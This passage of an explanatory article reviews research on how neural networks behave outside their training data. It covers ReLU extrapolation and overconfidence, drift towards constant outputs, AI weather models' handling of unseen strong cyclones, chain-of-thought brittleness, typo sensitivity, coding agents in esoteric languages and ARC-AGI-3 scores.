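$f(x)$ equals $x^2$ at each whole number in that range and is off by at most 0.25 in between. Its rightmost bend is at $x=2$, and its slope is 5 everywhere beyond that, so $f(10)$ is 44, while $10^2$ is 100.

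A trained network with more units follows the curve more closely and leaves the training range with a slope of about 6, which is the slope of $x^2$ at 3. If it continues along the tangent, its output is $6x-9$. That gives 51 at $x=10$, where the true value is 100, and 171 at $x=30$, where the true value is 900. The shortfall is $x^2-(6x-9)=(x-3)^2$, which is 0.01 at $x=3.1$ but grows without limit as $x$ increases.

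The same thing happens in networks with many layers and many inputs. For any input, each ReLU unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so the whole network reduces to one affine map $Vx+a$, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many patterns. A ray from the origin can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually stay in one region. From that point on, a single affine map gives all the outputs along the ray.

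More examples from the same range don't improve a network's predictions far outside it. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units on $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced examples. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly improved the position of the bends, and fitting them didn't require any bends outside the range.

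Other activation functions produce other shapes. When the same researchers used sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the network's output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is more relevant today because it is common in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A single GELU unit flattens out on only one side, and fitting $x^2$ normally takes some units that rise to the right and others that rise to the left. As a result, 14 of 15 trained GELU networks had straight slopes on both sides. One of these networks gave about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the true value is 40,000.

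### When a straight line is the right answer

The argument from convex regions doesn't establish where the last region begins, which could be farther out than any input the network would ever receive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins close to the training data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs just outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case.

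They also proved a version of this for networks with a single hidden layer. For any direction $v$, the average slope of the output over any further step from $tv$ approaches a constant $\beta_v$ as $t$ grows, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. The constant depends on the training data and the direction. The proof assumes an idealised form of training, the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but in the experiments the pattern held across different depths, widths and learning rates.

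A ReLU network therefore extrapolates well only if the true function is close to a straight line along each direction away from the origin. In the experiments, networks failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at zero but is straight along every line out from the origin.

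Even to learn a linear function, a ReLU network needs training data that cover all directions. Ordinary linear regression can recover a linear function of $d$ variables from $d$ independent examples. A ReLU network can have one slope for positive values of a variable and another for negative values, so examples with positive values don't determine its output for negative ones. Xu and colleagues prove, again for idealised training, that $2d$ examples are enough if they point both ways along each of $d$ perpendicular axes. With randomly drawn data, the network converges to the right linear function if the training distribution reaches every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues restricted some variables to one sign, or held one variable constant, errors outside the training data became much larger. They connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the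 training photographs, some combinations of features, and therefore some directions, are missing from the data.

Changing the activation function can make a curved function easy to extrapolate. Networks with tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer networks failed because stacked quadratic units produce polynomials of higher degree.

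The same idea helps explain why graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a graph, sometimes work on graphs much larger than any in their training data. An algorithm can find the length of the shortest route to a town by adding each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, then taking the minimum of these sums. If the designer builds the minimum into the architecture, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues obtained good predictions on unseen graph sizes and road lengths with such designs. But the designer has to know that the problem calls for a minimum, or search through many architectures.

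### Confidence without limit

A classifier's straight outermost pieces also affect its confidence. A typical classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{f_k(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Its confidence is the probability of the top class. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into its final region, where every score is a straight line in $\alpha$, so the top class's lead over the others usually grows at a constant rate. With two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=2$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$.

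Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is scaled up. The proof requires only that no two classes' scores have identical slopes in any region, which they consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only slows the rise.

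They then multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Training the networks to have low confidence on noise raised these factors to about $3\times10^{15}$ and 45. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the factor was 9.9 after the same training.

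The ReLU architecture makes confidence grow far from the training data, but not every kind of model behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, each training example's influence fades with distance. Every score therefore approaches zero far from all the examples, and all classes become equally probable.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and a valid image cannot be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues found that confidence fell on valid images from unfamiliar sources, rather than rising as it does in the theorem. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. The last two figures are still much too high, because those images belong to none of the network's ten classes.

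### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this fall in confidence is one case of a more general tendency. They found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier with the usual loss, this constant is the share of each class in the training labels. For a model trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average label. For a model that predicts both a number and its uncertainty, it is the average label with a wide margin of error.

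The experiments covered eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurred faces. Others were natural, such as testing on sketches after training on photographs, or testing on skin images from patients in another country. A simple classifier, trained to tell the training inputs from the new ones, measured the size of each shift. The score was the average probability it gave that the new inputs were new, which was 0.5 if it could not tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs tended to be to the constant.

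Shrinking outputs would explain only part of this. A classifier becomes less confident when all its scores shrink towards zero, but models that predict their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainty values under stronger shifts.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the measure of shift. If the new inputs are a narrow subset of the training data, such as only the night scenes, the simple classifier can recognise them easily and the score is high, although the model may handle them well. The distance to the constant is also comparable between datasets only if they have similar proportions of labels. The evidence on text is thin because it comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, and the team kept only the new reviews that the model had classified wrongly, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even without a shift, so this selection alone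 could have moved the outputs towards the constant.

In the proposed mechanism, the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds its biases $b$. After training, $W$ responds strongly to only a few directions, and the lists from familiar inputs lie mostly along them. Suppose, for simplicity, that $W$ passes on the first of two numbers and drops the second. A familiar input with $\phi=(3,1)$ leaves a signal of 3, while an unfamiliar one with $\phi=(1,3)$ is just as long but leaves a signal of 1. If this happens in three successive layers, the unfamiliar signal becomes 27 times weaker than the familiar one. The output then comes almost entirely from the biases, which are the same for every input.

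Kang and colleagues observed each of these steps. In networks for digits and small photographs, and in a larger one for ImageNet, less familiar inputs produced a weaker signal in the later layers, and less of that signal lay along the directions to which the weights respond. For the digit and small-photograph networks, they also calculated the output with the signal in a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

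Their theory explains why the signal fades more fully than it explains why the remaining constant is optimal. They prove that, in a simplified network with a single bias at the end, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias approximates the optimal constant if those examples contain the classes in about the same proportions as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

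They also report cases in which the drift does not occur. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced stronger signals inside the network than ordinary test images did, and outputs farther from the constant. The attack had probably pushed the inputs towards directions the weights respond to. The other case was a model that estimates people's ages from face photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but speckling them with impulse noise moved the estimates away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can still contain something the network responds to strongly, and no one can yet fully explain when this happens.

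A model that drifts towards a constant can still be confidently wrong. If 99% of the scans in a training set show healthy patients, the optimal constant is a 99% probability of "healthy", so a model that reverts to it will confidently label every unfamiliar scan healthy. Engineers can choose the loss so that the constant corresponds to a cautious action, such as abstaining. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible average value arouses less suspicion than an obviously absurd one.

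### How the same network can do both

In Hein and colleagues' theorem, an input moves away from the data by growing without limit in a fixed direction. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the inputs move away because their content changes, while their size stays about the same.

In both cases the outcome depends on whether the signal $W\phi$ or the bias $b$ is larger. Suppose that in some layer a familiar photograph produces a signal of 6 and the bias is 1. An unfamiliar photograph of the same brightness might produce a signal of 0.2, so the bias dominates and the output is close to a constant. Multiplying all the unfamiliar photograph's pixel values by 1,000 raises the signal to about 200 if the earlier layers pass the increase on. The bias then hardly matters, so one network can show both patterns.

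Rocha and colleagues separate the two cases by architecture, limiting their claim about runaway outputs to models that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation (layers that rescale internal signals to a standard size). This limit is sensible for predicted numbers but can mislead for classifiers. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, but Hein and colleagues proved that they can still approach 1, and near-certainty about one class is usually very far from the optimal constant.

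A model without normalisation that predicts electricity demand from temperature will probably extrapolate in a straight line when the temperature breaks a record. An image classifier given an unusual photograph is more likely to drift towards a constant output. Either behaviour gives the right answer only by luck or good design.

### How training examples influence a distant output

A more general account follows from a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020, which expresses a network's output in terms of its training examples. Write $\theta_t$ for the network's parameters (its weights and biases) at time $t$ during training. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_t)$ lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the output for input $x$. When training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on an example $x_n$, the output at $x$ changes too, to the extent that the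 gradients at $x$ and $x_n$ point the same way. The kernel

$$K_t(x,x_n)=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_n,\theta_t)$$

measures this overlap. If the training steps are infinitely small, adding up all the changes gives

$$f(x,\theta_T)=f(x,\theta_0)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x,x_n)\,g_n(t)\,dt,$$

where $g_n(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $n$ with respect to the network's output. For squared error, it is twice the current error on that example. The final output at any input is thus the initial output plus a weighted sum of corrections that training made for the examples.

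In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend this to the training methods engineers use, which take finite steps on random batches of examples. For these methods, the formula holds for the expected output, up to an error proportional to the step size. They point out that two inputs can be far apart in ordinary distance and still have similar gradients, or be close together and have different ones. This may partly explain why the convex hull of the training data predicts success so poorly.

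The formula shows both patterns of extrapolation. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to an output weight is the activation of the corresponding unit. Far from the data, the activation of a ReLU-like unit grows in proportion to the input, so the examples' contributions grow linearly. If an input activates none of the units that the examples activate, the only remaining overlap comes from the final bias, whose gradient is 1 for every input. The total correction is therefore the same constant for all such inputs.

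Guo and colleagues trace a network's remaining errors to the kernel's null space, roughly the part of the target function that corrections from the training examples cannot reach. They report that, in simple numerical experiments, gaps in the rank of the gradient space indicated that a network would fail to extrapolate. Their proofs require smooth networks and cover ReLU networks only within regions where no unit switches on or off. Calculating the kernel requires following the whole training run, so the formula is more useful for explaining an output than for predicting it.

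### Does extrapolation require the exact rule?

*Exactness at Inference*, a September 2026 preprint by Rocha and colleagues, draws a much stronger conclusion from failures like these, though other researchers have had little time to check it. Its criterion is that a model extrapolates only if its computation matches the mechanism that generated the data. This requires structural equivalence, meaning that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree by construction on every admissible input. A program that multiplies $x$ by itself meets this standard for $x^2$, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network fitted to examples of $x^2$ does not, however small its error on those examples.

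According to the paper, such a network isn't exact inside the training range either. When a straight piece of width $h$ joins two points on a smooth curve, the gap between the piece and the curve is at most $h^2\max|f''|/8$, where $f''$ is the curve's second derivative. For the hand-made network above, with $h=1$ and $f''=2$, this gives the maximum error of 0.25. Shifting each piece to balance the errors above and below it can halve the maximum error but not remove it. In 24 training runs on $x^2$, the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times this theoretical minimum. A network with twelve hidden units traced a circle as a twelve-cornered polygon, with a radius off by up to 0.08. Dense data keep these errors small enough to ignore, but only in the region the data cover.

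The criterion also explains successful extrapolation. The absolute value $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner at zero extrapolates it with almost no error. According to Rocha and colleagues, this requires an architecture that can represent the function exactly and data that show which of the representable functions is the right one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, it cannot learn the other forty-seven.

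Most systems combine components fitted to data with components that engineers designed. For these systems, the paper proposes that a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component on its inference path, the chain of calculations that leads to it, but not the limits of fitted components elsewhere. The test case was an inverse-square law in the plane, where the answer depends only on the distance from the centre. Some models calculated this distance exactly and passed it to a fitted network, which never received the angle. Their error was about 0.05 at angles absent from the training data, the same as at familiar angles. At unfamiliar distances their error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks without the built-in symmetry.

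Errors can also build up along the path. If each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and can double any error it receives, the total can reach about 105. If the steps pass errors on unchanged, the total is at most 0.002. A step that is exact adds no error of its own.

In the successful cases Rocha and colleagues review, people supplied the crucial structure: the rotational symmetry, the law of energy conservation, or the memory design that lets a model apply a rule to new objects. They infer that making a system larger improves only the part fitted to data. One of their own examples complicates this inference, because the system learned its rule from data. Evans and Grefenstette built a system that uses gradient descent to search for rules in a logical language people chose, then runs the rule it finds as an ordinary program. Trained on the integers from 0 to 6, it produced a program that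 worked on integers of any size.

Partial successes are a harder test of the criterion. The paper describes a network called GraIL, which fills in missing facts in databases and works on entities absent from its training data. GraIL fails the criterion because it scores each candidate fact with a fitted function, yet its predictions carry over fairly well. Rocha and colleagues reply that this kind of generalisation is graded rather than exact. They say that a continuous fitted system would refute their claim if it agreed exactly with the truth on a shift chosen by an adversary. Hardly any system could do that, because a model that isn't equivalent to the mechanism must differ from it on some input. The criterion is therefore close to being true by definition.

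A model can be reliable without being exact. If the tolerated error is 0.25, the tangent $6x-9$ is a reliable substitute for $x^2$ up to $x=3.5$, half a unit beyond the training range, where the error reaches $(3.5-3)^2=0.25$. The criterion correctly implies that the line must eventually fail, but finding where it fails requires knowing the true function, and for many tasks nobody does. For example, there is no formula for which arrangements of pixels show a dog, so no network can be checked against one. Image classifiers still label most new photographs of dogs correctly, but people have to measure how far that success extends.

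## Measured performance on unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers have the longest record of such measurements. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The new set still had a different distribution, and classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that most of this loss came from a subtle bias in the selection of the new images, which made them harder than the old ones.

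The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, however. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same for many other shifts, including satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. In a plot of each model's accuracy on unfamiliar images against its accuracy on familiar ones, with suitably rescaled axes, the points usually lie close to a line. That line can be well below the one where the two accuracies are equal, so even the best available model may do badly on unfamiliar images. A line fits poorly for some shifts, including certain artificial distortions and a set of microscope images of tissue.

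The line describes models whose accuracy varies widely, and it doesn't help anyone choose between models with nearly equal accuracy. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues, who found ordinary test scores useless for predicting which copy of a classifier would do best under stress. Their copies all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of unfamiliar images on which the usual correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy reverses, so that models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. They found coherent groups, some larger than half the unfamiliar test set. This could happen if the better models also rely more on a cue, such as the background, that helps on most images but misleads on others.

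### Weather models trained without strong cyclones

Weather archives allow a cleaner experiment than photographs, where it is hard to say exactly what the training data lacked. Researchers can delete one kind of event from the weather record, retrain the model, and test it on that event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with a model called FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example.

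FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast several days long. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Sun and colleagues built five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five models on each, from different random starting weights. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, since lower pressure means a stronger storm. For the first set, they removed every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three levels of the hurricane scale. A control set had the same size and mix of seasons but kept the strong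 cyclones. Two more sets lacked strong cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific, and the fifth kept all the data.

One study compared weather models trained with and without strong cyclones, testing them on all 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which had pressures below 970 hPa. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours in 2023. The models trained with strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover. In all of their forecasts, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days.

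The other storms showed the same pattern. When forecasts began while the cyclone was still weak, the models trained without strong cyclones showed some skill on the first day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the real storm approached 988 hPa, the edge of the training range. When forecasts began with an already strong cyclone, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. This tendency to return towards intensities seen in training resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues described, although nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

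Forecasting a Category 5 cyclone as a moderate Category 3 is dangerous, and nothing in the output showed that the forecast was wrong. Standard scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The control models did about as well as those trained on the complete archive, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure.

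Some of what the models learned about strong storms transferred between ocean basins. Models trained without one basin's strong cyclones predicted that all the Category 5 storms there would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. Models trained without the Western Pacific's strong cyclones still matched those trained on the complete archive for 3 of the 13 test storms in that basin. Sun and colleagues found this transfer surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location.

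Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, though the data contained plenty with pressures below 988 hPa. Contrasts between warm and cold air masses drive those systems, whereas tropical cyclones get their energy from rising moist air, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Performance on tropical cyclones therefore seems to depend on whether the training data contain storms that work the same way, not just storms with similarly low pressure.

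The team also checked whether the models respected a basic physical balance. In a strong cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly equals the outward push from the Earth's rotation and the wind's circular motion:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the speed of the circling wind, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, and $f$ a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The balance holds in ERA5, but in the models' forecasts it fails within about 200 km of the centre. It fails even in the models trained on the complete archive, which still forecast intensity fairly well, so the missing balance can't fully explain why the other models failed.

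These results cover only one architecture and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave the same way because those models learn the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Weather models in use

Operational models do have strong cyclones in their training data, so their record on extremes is more relevant to practice. How well they perform depends on which property of the storm one measures. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) concluded, as their title puts it, that *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. But Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, point out that much of the evidence against AI models comes from older ones that give a single forecast. They compared newer models, which produce an ensemble of possible forecasts, with the physics-based ensemble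 of the European weather centre ECMWF on 178 tropical cyclones.

The newer models were clearly better at predicting where a storm would be. For about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025, a model called FGN gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. A second AI model, GenCast, did so for 78%. The advantage over the physics-based ensemble was also larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, which is the opposite of what one would expect if these models handled only ordinary weather well. (The comparison left out another 12 storms because too few of the forecasts contained a storm that the tracking software could identify.)

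Both AI models still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Part of the error may come from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and a model that reproduced it perfectly would do the same.

A storm can therefore have a familiar path but an unfamiliar strength. Sun and colleagues note that large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine a cyclone's path. If this is right, models should do worse when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports this pattern for Pangu-Weather, another AI model. For cyclones from 2020 to 2024, it predicted paths better overall than physics-based models, but it did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

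More suitable training data can fix a known weakness. WeatherNext Cyclones is a global AI model trained on atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, it predicts cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models and gains more than a day of warning time on cyclone paths. Its inputs are coarser than those of the physics-based models, so high resolution was not essential. Transfer between regions may also help, because a storm that is new to one region can resemble storms elsewhere in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a follow-up by Sun and others, applies this idea to the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024.

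### Reasoning in models with known training data

Researchers outside the companies that build commercial language models cannot remove a topic from those models' training data, so they train small models on artificial tasks. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Their tasks involve transforming short strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The first turns APPLE into NCCYR, and the second then turns NCCYR into CCYRN.

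The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down each step. On combinations from the training data, they got every step right every time. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, moving a letter twice. These models got every step right in 0.01% of cases, although their training data included both operations. When the training data was less closely related to the test, the models never got every step right.

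The written steps also didn't reliably show whether the answer was right. In the test on the missing combination, the models wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave the wrong answer almost every time. In another test, they had to apply the two operations in the reverse of the order they had learned. They gave the right answer every time but wrote the wrong steps. This is possible because the order doesn't affect the result. Moving the A of APPLE to the end and then shifting the alphabet also gives CCYRN.

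Changes in length and format also hurt performance. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters so that their steps matched the length seen in training. Inserting a meaningless token into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing an existing token. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two public models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the same tasks.

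"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" concludes that chain-of-thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, which goes further than its evidence. Its error bound, like that of Ben-David and colleagues, allows failure but doesn't predict it. The training data also contained just two operations and at most three combinations of them, so training did little to make the models learn how to combine operations in general. Adding data from the missing combination, at about 15 examples in every 100,000, was generally enough for a model to learn it quickly.

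### How variety in the data can favour a rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the diversity of the data. Their models received a three-token example and the first two tokens of a second sequence, and had to predict that sequence's third token. The example followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat dog dog", for instance, "sun tree" should continue with "tree".

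In some training sets, each token appeared only in role A or only in role B. A model can then take a shortcut and answer ABA whenever the example ends in a token that always plays role A. Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The actual rule, which compares the tokens with each other, still works.

All the models did nearly perfectly on new examples with the familiar roles. On the reversed examples, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models trained with a much larger vocabulary did well, even though no training example contained a reversed role. The larger vocabulary apparently changed whether the models memorised each token's role or learned the rule, two solutions that are equally accurate on familiar roles. Memorising every role is easy with 100 tokens but hard with thousands, so the rule becomes easier to learn.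 In terms of the no-free-lunch argument, both functions still fit the training data, but the inductive bias now favoured the one that also works on reversed roles.

Researchers also looked for the rule inside the models by replacing the internal activity that represented one pattern with the activity for the other and counting how often the answer switched accordingly. In a separate experiment without fixed roles, the answer almost never switched with 100 tokens and two patterns, but it switched in 95% of cases with the same vocabulary and ten patterns. With small vocabularies, the switching also appeared if training continued long after the models had become accurate. Two models with the same test score can therefore use different methods, and a model can change its method while its score stays the same.

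The transformer architecture made surprisingly little difference. Three transformers, each without a feature that seemed useful for such rules, still learned them. So did a plain multilayer network, which succeeded and failed on the reversed examples in the same conditions as the transformers. These are toy tasks with a rule that fits on one line. It is much less clear whether variety has the same effect for medical advice, where no short rule covers the cases.

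### Misspelt questions and noisy transcripts

Inputs can also become unfamiliar gradually. *At the Edge of Understanding* gave misspelt text to a small model trained on clean stories and examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If an input is unlike the training data, the description should need more features or fit badly. As the share of misspelt words rose from zero to 100%, the number of active features grew almost linearly, by nearly 30% in total.

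The researchers then put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With one typo in each of 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning showed that it had detected the typos. Accuracy fell somewhat less on a version of the exam designed to avoid questions from the models' training data.

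These results are harder to interpret than those from the clean stories, because typos are not new to these models and can also remove information that a question needs. Scores also don't fall in proportion to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini lost about seven points when the share of affected words rose from zero to 5%, and only six more when it rose from 5% to 75%. Still, typos are common, and a few of them reduce these models' performance more than a small difference in an exam score would suggest.

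The same team tried to correct such problems by training Llama 3.1 8B so that its internal features for noisy text resembled those for clean text. The test used passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. The share of exact answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the noisy passages and from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean ones. The gap between the two shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6, so most of the benefit was a general improvement in the task rather than greater robustness to noise.

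### Programming in unfamiliar languages

Changing the programming language changes the form of a problem but keeps its content. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading language models on 80 short programming problems in five languages that hobbyists invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Unlambda builds everything from a few functions. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, but only 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

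The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the unfamiliar languages, the best result was 11.2%, and no model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels. The prompt included full documentation of the language. Three worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. (The first version of the benchmark, on the *EsoLang-Bench* website, gave lower figures, with about 90% in Python and 3.8% for the best model overall in the unfamiliar languages.)

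The kind of error depended on how rare the language was. In the three rarest languages, 70 to 100% of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were not valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid code, and its most common error was code that did the wrong thing.

Unfamiliarity is not the only obstacle, however, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Most professional programmers would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck at the first attempt, without running the program. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models better working conditions. Their agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked, keep useful code from one problem to the next, and submit each solution up to three times. The team left out Unlambda because its interpreter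 was too slow. The results for GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, were:

| Language | One answer, no examples | Up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | Agent with its own workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The first two columns come from Sharma and Chopra and the last from Sharma and colleagues.

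In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it themselves. Nobody had suggested this method, which let them refer to memory cells by name and reuse parts that worked. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When the researchers forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79. That is still far more than the five it had solved with limited feedback, so the chance to experiment must have helped as well.

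Weaker agents did not benefit from a written description of the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, but 64 when the researchers supplied a small library of working Python parts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 4 to 7.

Results on familiar code would not have predicted these differences. Six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real Python projects, but averaged between 11.3% and 99.7% across the four unfamiliar languages. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified but 88 points behind it in the unfamiliar languages.

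### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over coverage

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark was released in March, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

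The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, so it is the score to compare with earlier ones. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier moves and observations that the model can draw on. That score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and software. OpenAI says the model has saturated the benchmark, while the foundation says it isn't claiming the model is a general intelligence.

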